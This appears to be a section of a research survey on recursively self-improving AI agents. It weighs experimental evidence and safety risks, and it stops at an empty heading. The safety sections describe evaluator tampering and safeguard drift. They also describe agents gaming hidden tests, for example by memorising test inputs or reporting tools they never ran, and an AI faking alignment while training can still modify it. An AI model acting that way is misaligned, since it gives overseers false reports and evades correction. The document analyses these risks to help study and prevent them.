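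*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this rule but changed what an agent sees before it edits itself. In earlier systems, the agent saw the record of one failure. Here it can also see two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to separate a general weakness from a quirk of one task. It can also see how an agent from another family handled the same task.

In the Darwin system, people wrote the code that sets what kind of improvement an agent looks for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that code editable too. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both.

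*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², Weco AI's system for improving agents that do machine learning research. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite if it gets a better grade on data that the research agent never sees. The outer agent was a product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, and it didn't change during the main run. That run therefore used a fixed searcher whose candidates were research agents, although Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement.

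| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed, besides the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | The scores for programs and improvers |
| Darwin | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Choice of parents, archive, tests, part of the editing instructions |
| Huxley | A coding agent's scaffold | As for Darwin, with a different choice of parents |
| Mendel | A coding agent's scaffold | As for Huxley, including the kinds of evidence it shows |
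| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Choice of parents in the main experiments, tests |
| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffold | The outer agent, the acceptance rule, tests |

None of the six systems changes the language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold edits as faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, but weight changes as a more stable way to keep what a system has learned. A frozen model also limits how much scaffold edits can improve a system. The Darwin search finished at 50% on its selection of SWE-bench tasks. The Mendel search began at 68.3% on a similar selection, before any self-editing, because it used a much newer model. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes connecting the two kinds of change by turning the records of a scaffold search into training data for the next model, and reports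 438 such records.

### Runs with self-editing switched off

In the most direct control, the first agent makes every edit, and the new agents it produces never become editors. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin system this way, its scores rose early and then levelled off well below those of the full system.

One reason is that the fixed editor wasted more of its attempts. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) quotes figures showing that 51.3% of new agents could still edit code in the full system, compared with 32.5% with a fixed editor. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 usable agents compared with 26. However, removing the archive also lowered the share to 32.5%, so self-editing alone was not enough for a working search.

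Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, found a much smaller difference with newer models. Their agent doesn't take any benchmark tests during the search. It reads the records of its previous attempts to edit itself, including failed commands and awkward tools, and uses them to decide what to change next. Here is the average share of 120 SWE-bench tasks that the final agents solved:

| Editor | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek-V4 models |
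|---|---|---|
| No search (first agent) | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| First agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Each new agent makes the next edit | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Self-editing added 1.7 points in one case and 2.9 in the other, or two to four tasks. Each figure averages two agents from one search, so the differences could easily be luck. The method did save money by leaving out the tests. With the DeepSeek models, its search cost $4.03, compared with about $8 for searches that scored their candidates, and produced agents that did about as well.

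Hyperagents compared an editable meta agent with a fixed one on two tasks. On the first, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score over five runs of each was 0.71 with the editable meta agent and zero with the fixed one. The initial agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so the gap partly reflects whether the meta agent managed to fix the format. On the second task, writing reward functions for a simulated robot, the initial agent scored slightly above zero, and the final scores were 0.372 with the editable meta agent and 0.213 with the fixed one.

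On these tasks, editing the instructions by hand worked about as well as letting the system edit them. When the researchers rewrote the Darwin system's fixed instructions, it scored 0.59 on the papers and 0.348 on the robot, and the difference between its scores and the hyperagents' could be due to chance. Making the instructions editable did not help on programming tasks, where the original instructions already suited the work. Hyperagents went from 14% to 34% on the tasks used in the search, and the Darwin system went from 14% to 38%.

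These experiments suggest that self-editing helps most when the initial editor is weak or unsuited to its task. This would explain why it added so little to SelfSearch, whose models could already edit code well. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Do the improvements carry over?

A scaffold that has merely adapted to its test tasks should do poorly with other tasks or another model. Researchers have checked this for several systems:

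| Scaffold | New conditions | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, from SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin, from SWE-bench | o3-mini instead of Claude | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin, from SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Huxley, from Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro, a harder version | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Mendel, from Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
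| SelfSearch, from DeepSeek | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 79.2% and 76.7% |

Most of the gains remain, so the searches did find better scaffolds. The AIDE² agent also did better than its starting version on four benchmarks not used in the search, and it matched or beat Weco's own product on all of them. It had learned to keep several approaches open instead of always building on the best solution, and to summarise its history instead of rereading all of it. The summaries made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

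But transfer doesn't show whether self-editing was necessary, because a fixed searcher might have found the same scaffolds. AIDE² found its scaffold with a fixed outer agent. SelfSearch, which started from a modified version of the Darwin system's first agent, soon added tools for viewing parts of files and replacing exact text, as the Darwin system had. Language models were trained on the code of many agents with such tools, so two searches could both arrive at them without either searcher having improved at searching.

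### Comparisons on equal budgets

Liu and colleagues gave the Huxley and Mendel systems the same model, the same first agent, and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both started at 68.3%. Huxley reached 73.3% and Mendel 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, both started at 50.8%, and Huxley reached 77.9% and Mendel 93.2%. Mendel kept its lead in a test on all 225 Polyglot exercises. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeats.

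This comparison measures the value of a change that people made to the fixed part of the searcher, not the value of self-editing, because both systems edit themselves. The same is true of the earlier step from the Darwin Gödel Machine to the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The agents improved their tools and workflows, while human researchers improved the rules for choosing parents and the evidence that agents see. A fixed searcher could use both of the researchers' improvements.

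In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to test fewer edits by predicting which ones would help. Each run first tests 96 edits and fits a simple formula that predicts an edit's success from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the edit. Then, in each of 24 rounds, the formula ranks eight new edits and the search tests only the top one.

On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, every method had a budget of 8,496 evaluations. Fitting the formula used 6,144 of them, not counting the tests of the parents. With GPT-4o, the predicted edits led to an agent that solved 87.0% of the held-out problems, compared with 85.1% for the Huxley rule and 81.2% for the first scaffold. The lead over Huxley was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods were level at 86.6% and 86.5%. The near tie isn't surprising,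 because the formula's predictions were only weakly related to the edits' real scores. Each run fitted its own formula. A formula that could serve many searches would be more useful, because they would share the evaluations needed to fit it.

A self-editing search should also beat simply giving the first agent more attempts at each task. *Dalek* cites a study in which automatic scaffold search didn't consistently beat extra attempts on a matched budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems that their developers call recursively self-improving and found that only 33 compared the system with an alternative on a matched budget.

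### Is the new searcher better than the old one?

A run that rewrites its own searcher can outscore a run with a fixed searcher even if its final searcher is no better than its first, because the two runs soon work on different programs. For example, if any searcher would gain 10 points starting from program X and 80 points starting from program Y, a new searcher that starts from Y will look far better than an old one that starts from X, even though the two are equally good. A swap test avoids this problem by starting the old and new searchers from the same program with the same budget.

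Of the 90 studies in the audit, 26 claim to have produced a better improver, but only four ran a swap test on a matched budget. Three of these tests favoured the new improver, including MetaRSI's, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system and the original added 4.9. The fourth test, in STOP, had mixed results.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test on AIDE². They took the agent that the main run had reached after 47 rewrites and put it in charge of the outer loop as the searcher. They compared it with Weco's human-designed product in the same role, running each three times for 50 steps from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for Weco's product. The evolved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's product, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs of each inconclusive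 and say that more would be prohibitively expensive.

Hyperagents provides the best evidence that a searcher can become better by rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them the new task of improving an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the evolved and original meta agents so that neither could improve further, and started both from the same task agent. After 50 rounds, the evolved meta agents raised the median score from zero to 0.62, while the original left it at zero. The evolved meta agents had added a record of past scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds, which are useful in any subject.

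Chen and colleagues did not accept an earlier version of this experiment as a swap test because it moved the task agent along with the meta agent. The November 2026 version separates the two, and moving only the task agent gave a score of just 0.10. The starting score of zero was again partly due to format, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

The advantage also shrank in longer runs. After 200 rounds with self-editing switched on, searches that started with the evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and searches that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. If the searches from scratch needed all 200 rounds to match what the evolved meta agents achieved in 50, the head start saved 150 rounds on the first new subject, more than the 100 rounds spent evolving a hyperagent. The head start saved fewer rounds if the searches from scratch caught up much sooner.

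### Do later rounds improve faster?

In the main AIDE² run, the seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the first two took six steps and the other five took 79. If gains compounded, we would expect improvements to come faster as a run went on, but this run doesn't test that because the outer agent never changed.

Counting accepted changes can also mislead. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a search tested 99 useless changes and kept every one whose noisy score beat the best so far, it would keep about four on average. The three complete AIDE² runs accepted seven, two and four. The evidence that AIDE² made real progress therefore comes almost entirely from its results on the four outside benchmarks.

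A slowdown is just as hard to interpret, because the remaining tasks get harder as the score approaches its limit. Measuring compounding requires repeating the swap test with searchers from several stages of a run and checking whether each one's advantage over its predecessor grows. None of the experiments above does this. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

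### From programming tasks to learning algorithms

Programming tasks are convenient for studying self-editing because rewriting an agent's code is itself a programming task. Zhang and colleagues relied on this connection in the Darwin system, but it is weaker in other domains. A searcher for learning algorithms has to design fair experiments, recognise a lucky training run, and judge whether an idea will work on larger models. An agent can get better at replacing text in files without improving at any of these. When the researchers moved the Darwin system to the paper and robot tasks without changing its instructions, its median score was zero on both.

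AIDE² comes closest to the search for learning algorithms. Its improved agents also did better on MLE-Bench, which consists of machine learning competitions, and on FML-Bench, which uses real research code. But a competition entry only has to predict well on one dataset, while a learning algorithm has to work on many. The agent from step 47 did best on MLE-Bench, ahead of the final agent from step 85, so later gains on the search's own score didn't carry over to this benchmark.

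The larger obstacle is the compute that training runs need. A single search by RLDiscover, described earlier, took about 87 GPU-hours. Trying 99 changes to that searcher, as AIDE² did with its research agent, would take about 8,600 GPU-hours at one search per change, and three times as much with three repeats. If the improved searcher used 20% less compute, it would save about 17 GPU-hours per search and need roughly 500 searches to make up for the 8,600 GPU-hours used to improve it. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a better searcher might also find algorithms that the old one would never reach.

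None of the systems in this section has searched for a reusable learning algorithm both with and without self-editing. The learning algorithms that program search has found so far, from AutoML-Zero's version of backpropagation to Lion, came from fixed searchers.

### What the September 2026 survey concludes

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September survey (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", improve how they produce later ones. It also finds that existing studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The experiments above support both conclusions, since MetaRSI and Hyperagents are examples of better improvers in limited settings and no system has shown steady acceleration.

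Some developers are more optimistic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains of hyperagents compound across runs, but they tested this in the experiment that ended at 0.64 and 0.61. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which it expects to make AI improve exponentially. It also reports that its systems have produced "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment", which it treats as a central engineering problem.

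## Is the search safer when the searcher cannot change itself?

Keeping the searcher fixed removes some dangers but not others. If people check the searcher's evaluator and selection rule before a run, they know that the same code will still be running at the end. But candidate programs can still exploit a badly chosen score, and a powerful learning algorithm is just as easy to misuse whichever kind of searcher found it.

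| Danger | With a fixed searcher | What self-editing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the evaluator | Possible if candidates can reach it | The system needs write access to some of its own code |
| Drift (losing safeguards over many rewrites) | Possible when candidates build on earlier ones | Rewrites can also remove the searcher's own checks |
| Specification gaming | Possible whenever the score is flawed | An agent that gamed its score may write the next versions |
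| A learned system with aims of its own | Unlikely in a short program, harder to rule out in a large model | Such a system could influence its successors |
| Unreadable code | The winner may be hard to read | People have to read the new searchers too |
| Misuse of a better learning method | Possible | Nothing, unless it finds better methods |

### Tampering with the evaluator

Tampering means changing how the system calculates or records the score, as EURISKO's rule H59 did when it took credit for other rules' conjectures. AutoML-Zero's candidates couldn't tamper, even without a rule against it, because they consisted of mathematical operations on a small memory, and none of those operations could open a file or change the evaluator's code.

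Language models usually write candidates in general-purpose languages such as Python, which can open files, start other programs and redefine basic functions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, quotes a user whose search had produced a new type of list that redefined "length". AlphaEvolve is a fixed searcher, and this did not require changing the evaluator. If the evaluator uses the length reported by a candidate's own objects, the candidate controls part of the score. A fixed searcher therefore prevents tampering only if the evaluator runs separately and does all the measuring itself.

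*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that evolves agents' scaffolds under strict confinement. Every test runs in an isolated container with no network access and limited memory and time. The container never holds the solutions or the held-out tasks. Before each editing step, the system saves a copy of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests, and later restores them so that edits to these files can't carry over to the next evaluation.

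These precautions can also protect the evaluator when the searcher edits itself, but they are harder to set up. With a fixed searcher, engineers can deny candidates access to all of the searcher's code. A self-editing searcher has to be able to change some of that code, so engineers must make sure that nothing it can edit is able to interfere with scoring.

Engineers may also later let a system change parts of itself that they first kept fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents, but Zhang and colleagues explain that they kept these parts fixed to save compute. They suggest letting agents rewrite them in future work.

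Some researchers change the evaluator on purpose. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search in which agents and evaluators evolve together. One experiment varied the tasks instead of the evaluator. Agents designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, and the search scored them on walking, with jumping as the held-out task. All five runs with changing tasks produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five runs with a static evaluator. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to changing tasks would still happen about a fifth of the time. The result suggests that freezing the evaluation may reduce performance somewhat, but the experiment didn't measure tampering.

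### Losing safeguards over many rewrites

A safeguard can stop working without tampering. Suppose an agent checks for permission before every protected action, and a later version of the agent saves time by storing the answer and checking again only when a local version number changes. This version passes every test. Then the service adds a way to withdraw permission without changing that number. If permission is withdrawn this way, the agent keeps acting without it.

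*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this kind of failure. Each history of revisions starts with a correct program that handles login sessions, file access, approval of tools or user consent. In every generation, a language model writes two new versions to make the program more efficient or easier to maintain. The tests mix requests with changes in permission and check that the program still does permitted work, so it can't pass by refusing everything. One set of tests provides feedback and determines which programs may run. A second set supports returning to older versions, and a third, which the search never uses, measures the result.

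In the first experiment, three language models optimised programs in 72 histories. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new way to lose permission, like the one in the example above. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 took forbidden actions, even though they had passed all the earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail to do permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original programs, which checked permission every time, all still worked.

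The second experiment used archive and selection code from OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. It compared searches that kept using old scores with searches that rescored the archive under the new rules:

| Scores used after the rules changed | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events | Fully correct on the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
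| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Every archive with an unsafe winner also contained a correct program, but the old scores ranked the unsafe program higher. Three failures remained after rescoring, which shows that retesting can only catch problems the tests detect.

Detecting a failure isn't always enough to stop it. Many searchers keep the current program when no new one passes, even if the current one has also failed. This happened in 14 cases in a third experiment. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current one restored it in none.

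The success of a repair also depends on which version of the program the language model edits. The model had six generations to repair each of 42 failed programs. When it edited the current version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when it edited the original. The difference was largest with Qwen3 Coder and small or absent with the other two models.

All the editors in this study were fixed, so drift doesn't require self-editing. It can happen whenever new programs inherit changes from old ones. With self-editing, the searcher's checks could drift too. For example, a rewrite that saved money by skipping a retest would make every later selection less reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave to future work the case where editors evolve along with the programs.

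Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that repeated self-modification in the Darwin Gödel Machine could amplify misalignment over generations if the tests leave out safety. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. A proof that safeguards will survive self-modification would be better than a test, but the self-trust problem makes such proofs hard to find for a system that rewrites its own reasoning.

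### Specification gaming needs no self-editing

A candidate program can exploit a flawed score even when the searcher cannot change itself. In 2013, Leon, a fixed searcher, produced a sorting program that dropped repeated elements. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, candidates often game the score in AlphaEvolve experiments, and users put a lot of work into closing loopholes.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to measure how much coding agents do this. It has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An agent can run visible tests, which check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query. The hidden tests add no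 new requirements, so a correct program should pass both sets. *SpecBench* measures gaming as the gap between the two pass rates.

The agents passed almost all the visible tests. But Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests with each of three fixed search methods, one of which followed Karpathy's autoresearch loop. Longer programs tended to have larger gaps, and running the search for longer didn't reliably close them.

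The gap probably overstates gaming, because a program also fails the hidden tests if the agent couldn't get the features to work together. This would help explain why weaker models had larger gaps. Some cases are harder to explain this way, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Searches for better agents have the same problem. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop reporting the results of tools they hadn't used. The agent with the perfect score hadn't solved this, though the runner-up had made real progress. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² agents on writing fast code for graphics chips, a kind of task the search hadn't used. The rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32% over the run, while the rate for Weco's human-designed agent was 39%.

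The AIDE² result is encouraging because the search never directly rewarded agents for avoiding such tricks. But it comes from a single run with a fixed outer agent, so it isn't evidence about self-editing.

Gaming the score does more damage when a search builds new programs from its highest scorers. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent repeatedly, which spreads its trick through the population. In a self-editing search, an agent that gamed its score may also write the next agents, and it may be a poor editor.

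### Could a found learning algorithm have aims of its own?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training could produce a model with an objective different from the one people trained it on. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good weights. If the trained model is an optimiser too, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Their argument has four main steps:

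1. Varied tasks favour models that optimise. Training can prepare a separate response for each situation, or it can build a model that works out a response when the situation arises. The second method becomes more attractive as the number of situations grows.
2. Training selects models by their behaviour and doesn't see their objectives. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same reward. They behave differently once the doors are blue.
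3. Many wrong objectives fit the same training data as the right one, and some are simpler or easier to pursue. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but people mostly care about things like food and company, which used to have the same effect.
4. A capable model with the wrong objective might behave well only while training lasts. For this, its objective has to extend beyond the next change to its weights. It also has to model the fact that training is selecting for some objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end.

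A formula in the paper illustrates the first step. Suppose training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the number of policies left to consider, and $N$ situations each need a different policy. If the model can do $x$ bits of optimisation for itself in each situation, and building that ability costs $f(x)$ bits, then each situation gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and training can use 400 of them to build an ability that supplies 50 bits in each situation. With five situations, each gets 170 bits if training builds the ability and 200 if it doesn't. With a hundred situations, each gets 56 bits with the ability and 10 without it.

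Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with an agent whose objective is to reach corner B of a small grid, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. It has five attempts, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B first, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B in the other three attempts. They call this deceptive alignment. They describe their work as speculative and wrote in 2019 that current systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

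The first step resembles the reason AutoML-Zero needed varied tasks to find a program that learns. Such a program is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition if it searches for weights that reduce an error. However, they set this case aside because people who search for an optimiser expect to find one, and their paper is about optimisers that appear in a search for something else.

The second and third steps apply to found learning algorithms in a mild form. The search that found DQNReg scored candidates by the reward their agents collected, but the loss it found also penalises high predictions. Agents trained with DQNReg therefore minimise a loss that differs from the reward measure used in the search. This worked well on the search tasks and might not work elsewhere, but anyone who reads the formula can see the extra term.

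The fourth step doesn't apply to short programs. Lion's three lines of arithmetic contain no representation of the search that found them, so Lion can't adjust its behavior in response to that search. DiscoRL's rule is harder to inspect because it is a neural network, but it works with agents' outputs and rewards, which contain little information about how people selected the rule.

The argument is stronger for large models involved in the search. An optimiser found by the search might train a large model that turns out to be a mesa-optimiser, but so might Adam, and nobody seems to have measured whether the choice of optimiser matters. Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing research was on networks that learn new tasks without changing their weights. These networks store what they learn in their internal activity, where it is hard to read.

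The language model that writes the candidates could also have a wrong objective. If the searcher is fixed, the model can influence only the candidates, and the evaluator stays the same. But if the searcher can edit itself, the model can also influence the code that will prompt it and choose among its later proposals.

Self-editing might also help meet two of the conditions for deceptive alignment, which are an objective that lasts across updates and some knowledge of what the search selects for. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most likely when good performance requires planning across updates, for example because actions have permanent consequences. An agent's edits to its own code have such consequences for its successors. The Darwin system's agents also read the logs of their own tests, from which they can learn something about what the search selects for. But in the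 six systems compared in the previous section, the language model's weights stay frozen, so the search can't train a new objective into the model. This concern would be more serious for a system that also retrained its own model.

### Unreadable code and misuse

A fixed searcher can produce a learning algorithm that is hard to understand, as AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL did. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's logic increasingly complex and difficult to oversee. Their archive records every change, so people can trace an agent back to the first version.

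When the searcher is fixed, reviewers can judge the result by reading the winning program and relying on their earlier check of the searcher. If the searcher edits itself, they may also need to check its earlier versions, because each one influenced which programs came next.

The risk of misuse doesn't depend on how the search worked. If a learning algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model, it does so for harmful models too. Confining candidate programs during the search doesn't prevent this, because the danger begins when somebody uses the algorithm it found. Developers can limit who receives the algorithm, but a method as short as Lion would be difficult to keep secret once many people knew it.

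### How well do the remedies work?

*Harmony Harness* shows that protecting the evaluator is not enough. With the scoring files protected, one version of the search reported perfect scores on 30 security tasks, where the original scaffold had a combined score of 46.7. The evolved scaffolds contained guesses about the kind of bug in those tasks. The paper attributes the failure to the rule for accepting changes, which used the same tasks the proposer was trying to improve on. Its evidence for the finished system is two held-out results, 86.7 and 66.7.

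Hiding the tests helps reduce gaming. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more common when agents could see the functions that checked them. AIDE² also hides its grading data from the research agent. But the outer agent sees the grades of earlier versions, so over 99 rewrites the system can still gradually fit the hidden tests.

Reviewing agents can catch tricks that the tests miss. AlphaEvolve's users had a critique agent that looked for common loopholes before a search began. It was good at finding known loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a separate agent read each candidate that passes evaluation. The search can't use a candidate as a parent if that agent concludes that it exploits the evaluator.

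Such a reviewer has to be very reliable, because a long search can produce many programs that game the score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates do so, and the reviewer catches each one independently with 90% probability. The chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and the search may well select it because its score is inflated.

People should therefore also read the winning code, which is practical when the winner is short, as it was for Lion and AutoML-Zero. This is an advantage of searching for compact learning algorithms, whether or not the searcher can change itself. Reading the code is much less practical when the winner is an agent with thousands of lines.

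For drift, the October study supports retesting a program under the current rules before it runs. If it fails, the system should switch to an older version that passes, or pause if there isn't one. In 288 sets of matched histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that full testing and checked rollback each ended with fully correct programs that still used over 43% fewer resources to run, on average, than the originals. That figure leaves out the resources used for testing, so a program that runs only a few times might not save anything. The researchers also assume that the tests are correct.

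### The 2009 argument about rebuilding EURISKO

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* started a long argument about whether the project would be dangerous. Yudkowsky objected that safe self-modification has to be precise, which requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. EURISKO kept whatever worked. He called this "a path that leads to shattered planets" if people followed it far enough, but added that EURISKO itself was only a first step.

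Others thought the project could be useful. One commenter argued that even limited success would provide another example of how intelligence can work, besides animal brains. Another suggested restricting the program to mathematics, letting it output only proofs, and resetting it after each run. Critics replied that people could adapt the method to other subjects, and that untrusted code is hard to isolate.

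A commenter called rwallace thought fear of the program was more dangerous than the program itself, because humanity needs better software to survive its other problems and warnings like Yudkowsky's could drive talented people away from building it. A critic split this argument into six claims, gave each a rough probability, and multiplied them to get about 1 in 50,000. Another participant considered ad hoc programs a dead end, "even for destroying the world".

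rwallace also argued that strong recursive self-improvement is impossible. To test whether a new version is good at making its successor, you have to test the successor, which means testing that version's successor, and so on. The reply was that abilities tend to go together, so you can test the new version on ordinary programming problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine later relied on this same assumption.

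EURISKO now runs again, and nobody has reported any harm from it. This supports the view that the program itself was harmless, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection, which was about where the approach might lead. Today's self-editing agents still depend on tests instead of the precise theory he wanted.

### Has anyone compared the two at equal capability?

No published study seems to have compared the safety of fixed and self-editing searchers at equal capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments come closest, because they include a version in which the first agent makes every edit, but Zhang and colleagues compared only how well the resulting agents could program. The October study measured safety in detail but used only fixed editors.

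A comparison between searchers that can and cannot edit themselves has to hold capability equal, because capability affects the results. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. If self-editing produced a better programmer, self-editing might appear safer for that reason alone. A stronger agent could also be better at finding loopholes, which would make self-editing appear less safe.

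A fair test would give both searches the same starting agent, language model, and total budget. Researchers would then pair agents with similar held-out scores and compare how often they game a new set of tasks, take forbidden actions after a rule change, or try to write to protected files. If the true gaming rates were 40% and 30%, they would need about 350 independent attempts from each kind of searcher for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Attempts by agents from the same run aren't independent, so the comparison would also need many runs.

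## Does the loop close anyway when the results help build the next AI model?

AlphaEvolve never edits its own code, but one of its searches made Gemini, the language model that writes its candidate programs, cheaper to train. A newer Gemini may then write better candidates, and some of those may make the next Gemini even cheaper to train. In a July 2026 survey, Wen calls AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

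### From a 23% gain to a 1% gain

Training a large model is mostly multiplying large matrices. These don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so a short program called a kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies those. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and details of the chip. Engineers used to write rules by hand for choosing it, or run a separate search for every new shape.

DeepMind had AlphaEvolve search for a better rule. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, used half the shapes in the search and held out the rest to test the winner. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. Candidates could change only how the kernel divided the work, not the multiplication itself, so a bad one could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong.

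Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) reports that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The second figure is so much smaller because of Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process saves only time that this part was using. If the kernel took up a share $p$ of the training time, making it 23% faster saves

$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,p$$

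For this to equal 1%, $p$ has to be about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened the training by only about 5%.

The new rule makes the chips work faster without changing how Gemini learns. A better optimiser, a better loss or more efficient hardware would enter the loop in the same way. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Its first change to a TPU circuit added less, because other design software found the same saving independently. According to Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design the next TPUs, but the update has no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

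In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, finds the 1% impressive but thinks DeepMind has published too little for anyone to judge it. He would also like to know how much human time, computing and trial and error the system's results required.

### When do gains compound?

Suppose that one unit of gain in one round makes possible $k$ units in the next, which make possible $k^2$ in the round after that, and so on. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the total is

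$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k$ at 0.5 the total is 2, and with $k$ at 0.9 it is 10. From $k = 1$ on, there is no limit:

| $k$ | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 9.58 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 30.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 164 | None |

After three rounds, a loop that will fade out (0.9) looks so much like one that will run away (1.1) that nobody could tell them apart with noisy measurements.

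The kernel search gives an idea of how small $k$ can be. Saving 1% of the training time lets the same chips do about 1% more training. Suppose the next search would have saved another 1% anyway, and the extra training makes its result 1% better. It then saves 1.01% instead of 1%. The first 1% saving has added 0.01 percentage points to the next one, so $k$ is 0.01. Nobody has measured the real value, which could be higher or lower.

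People could still cut training time substantially by running many such searches. If each one saved 1% of the remaining training time, 69 of them would halve it. But most of that gain would come from people starting 69 searches, and very little from one search helping the next.

The formula also leaves out how long each round takes. With $k$ at 1.1, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes about seven weeks if a round lasts a week, but over three and a half years if it lasts six months. AlphaEvolve's developers wrote in 2025 that the gains were moderate and that the feedback took months to reach the next version.

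$k$ can also change between rounds. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 every round, the gains grow at first, from 1 to 1.2 to 1.32, then shrink, and the total stays below 8.4. A loop can therefore accelerate for a while even if its total gain is limited.

### What raises or lowers k?

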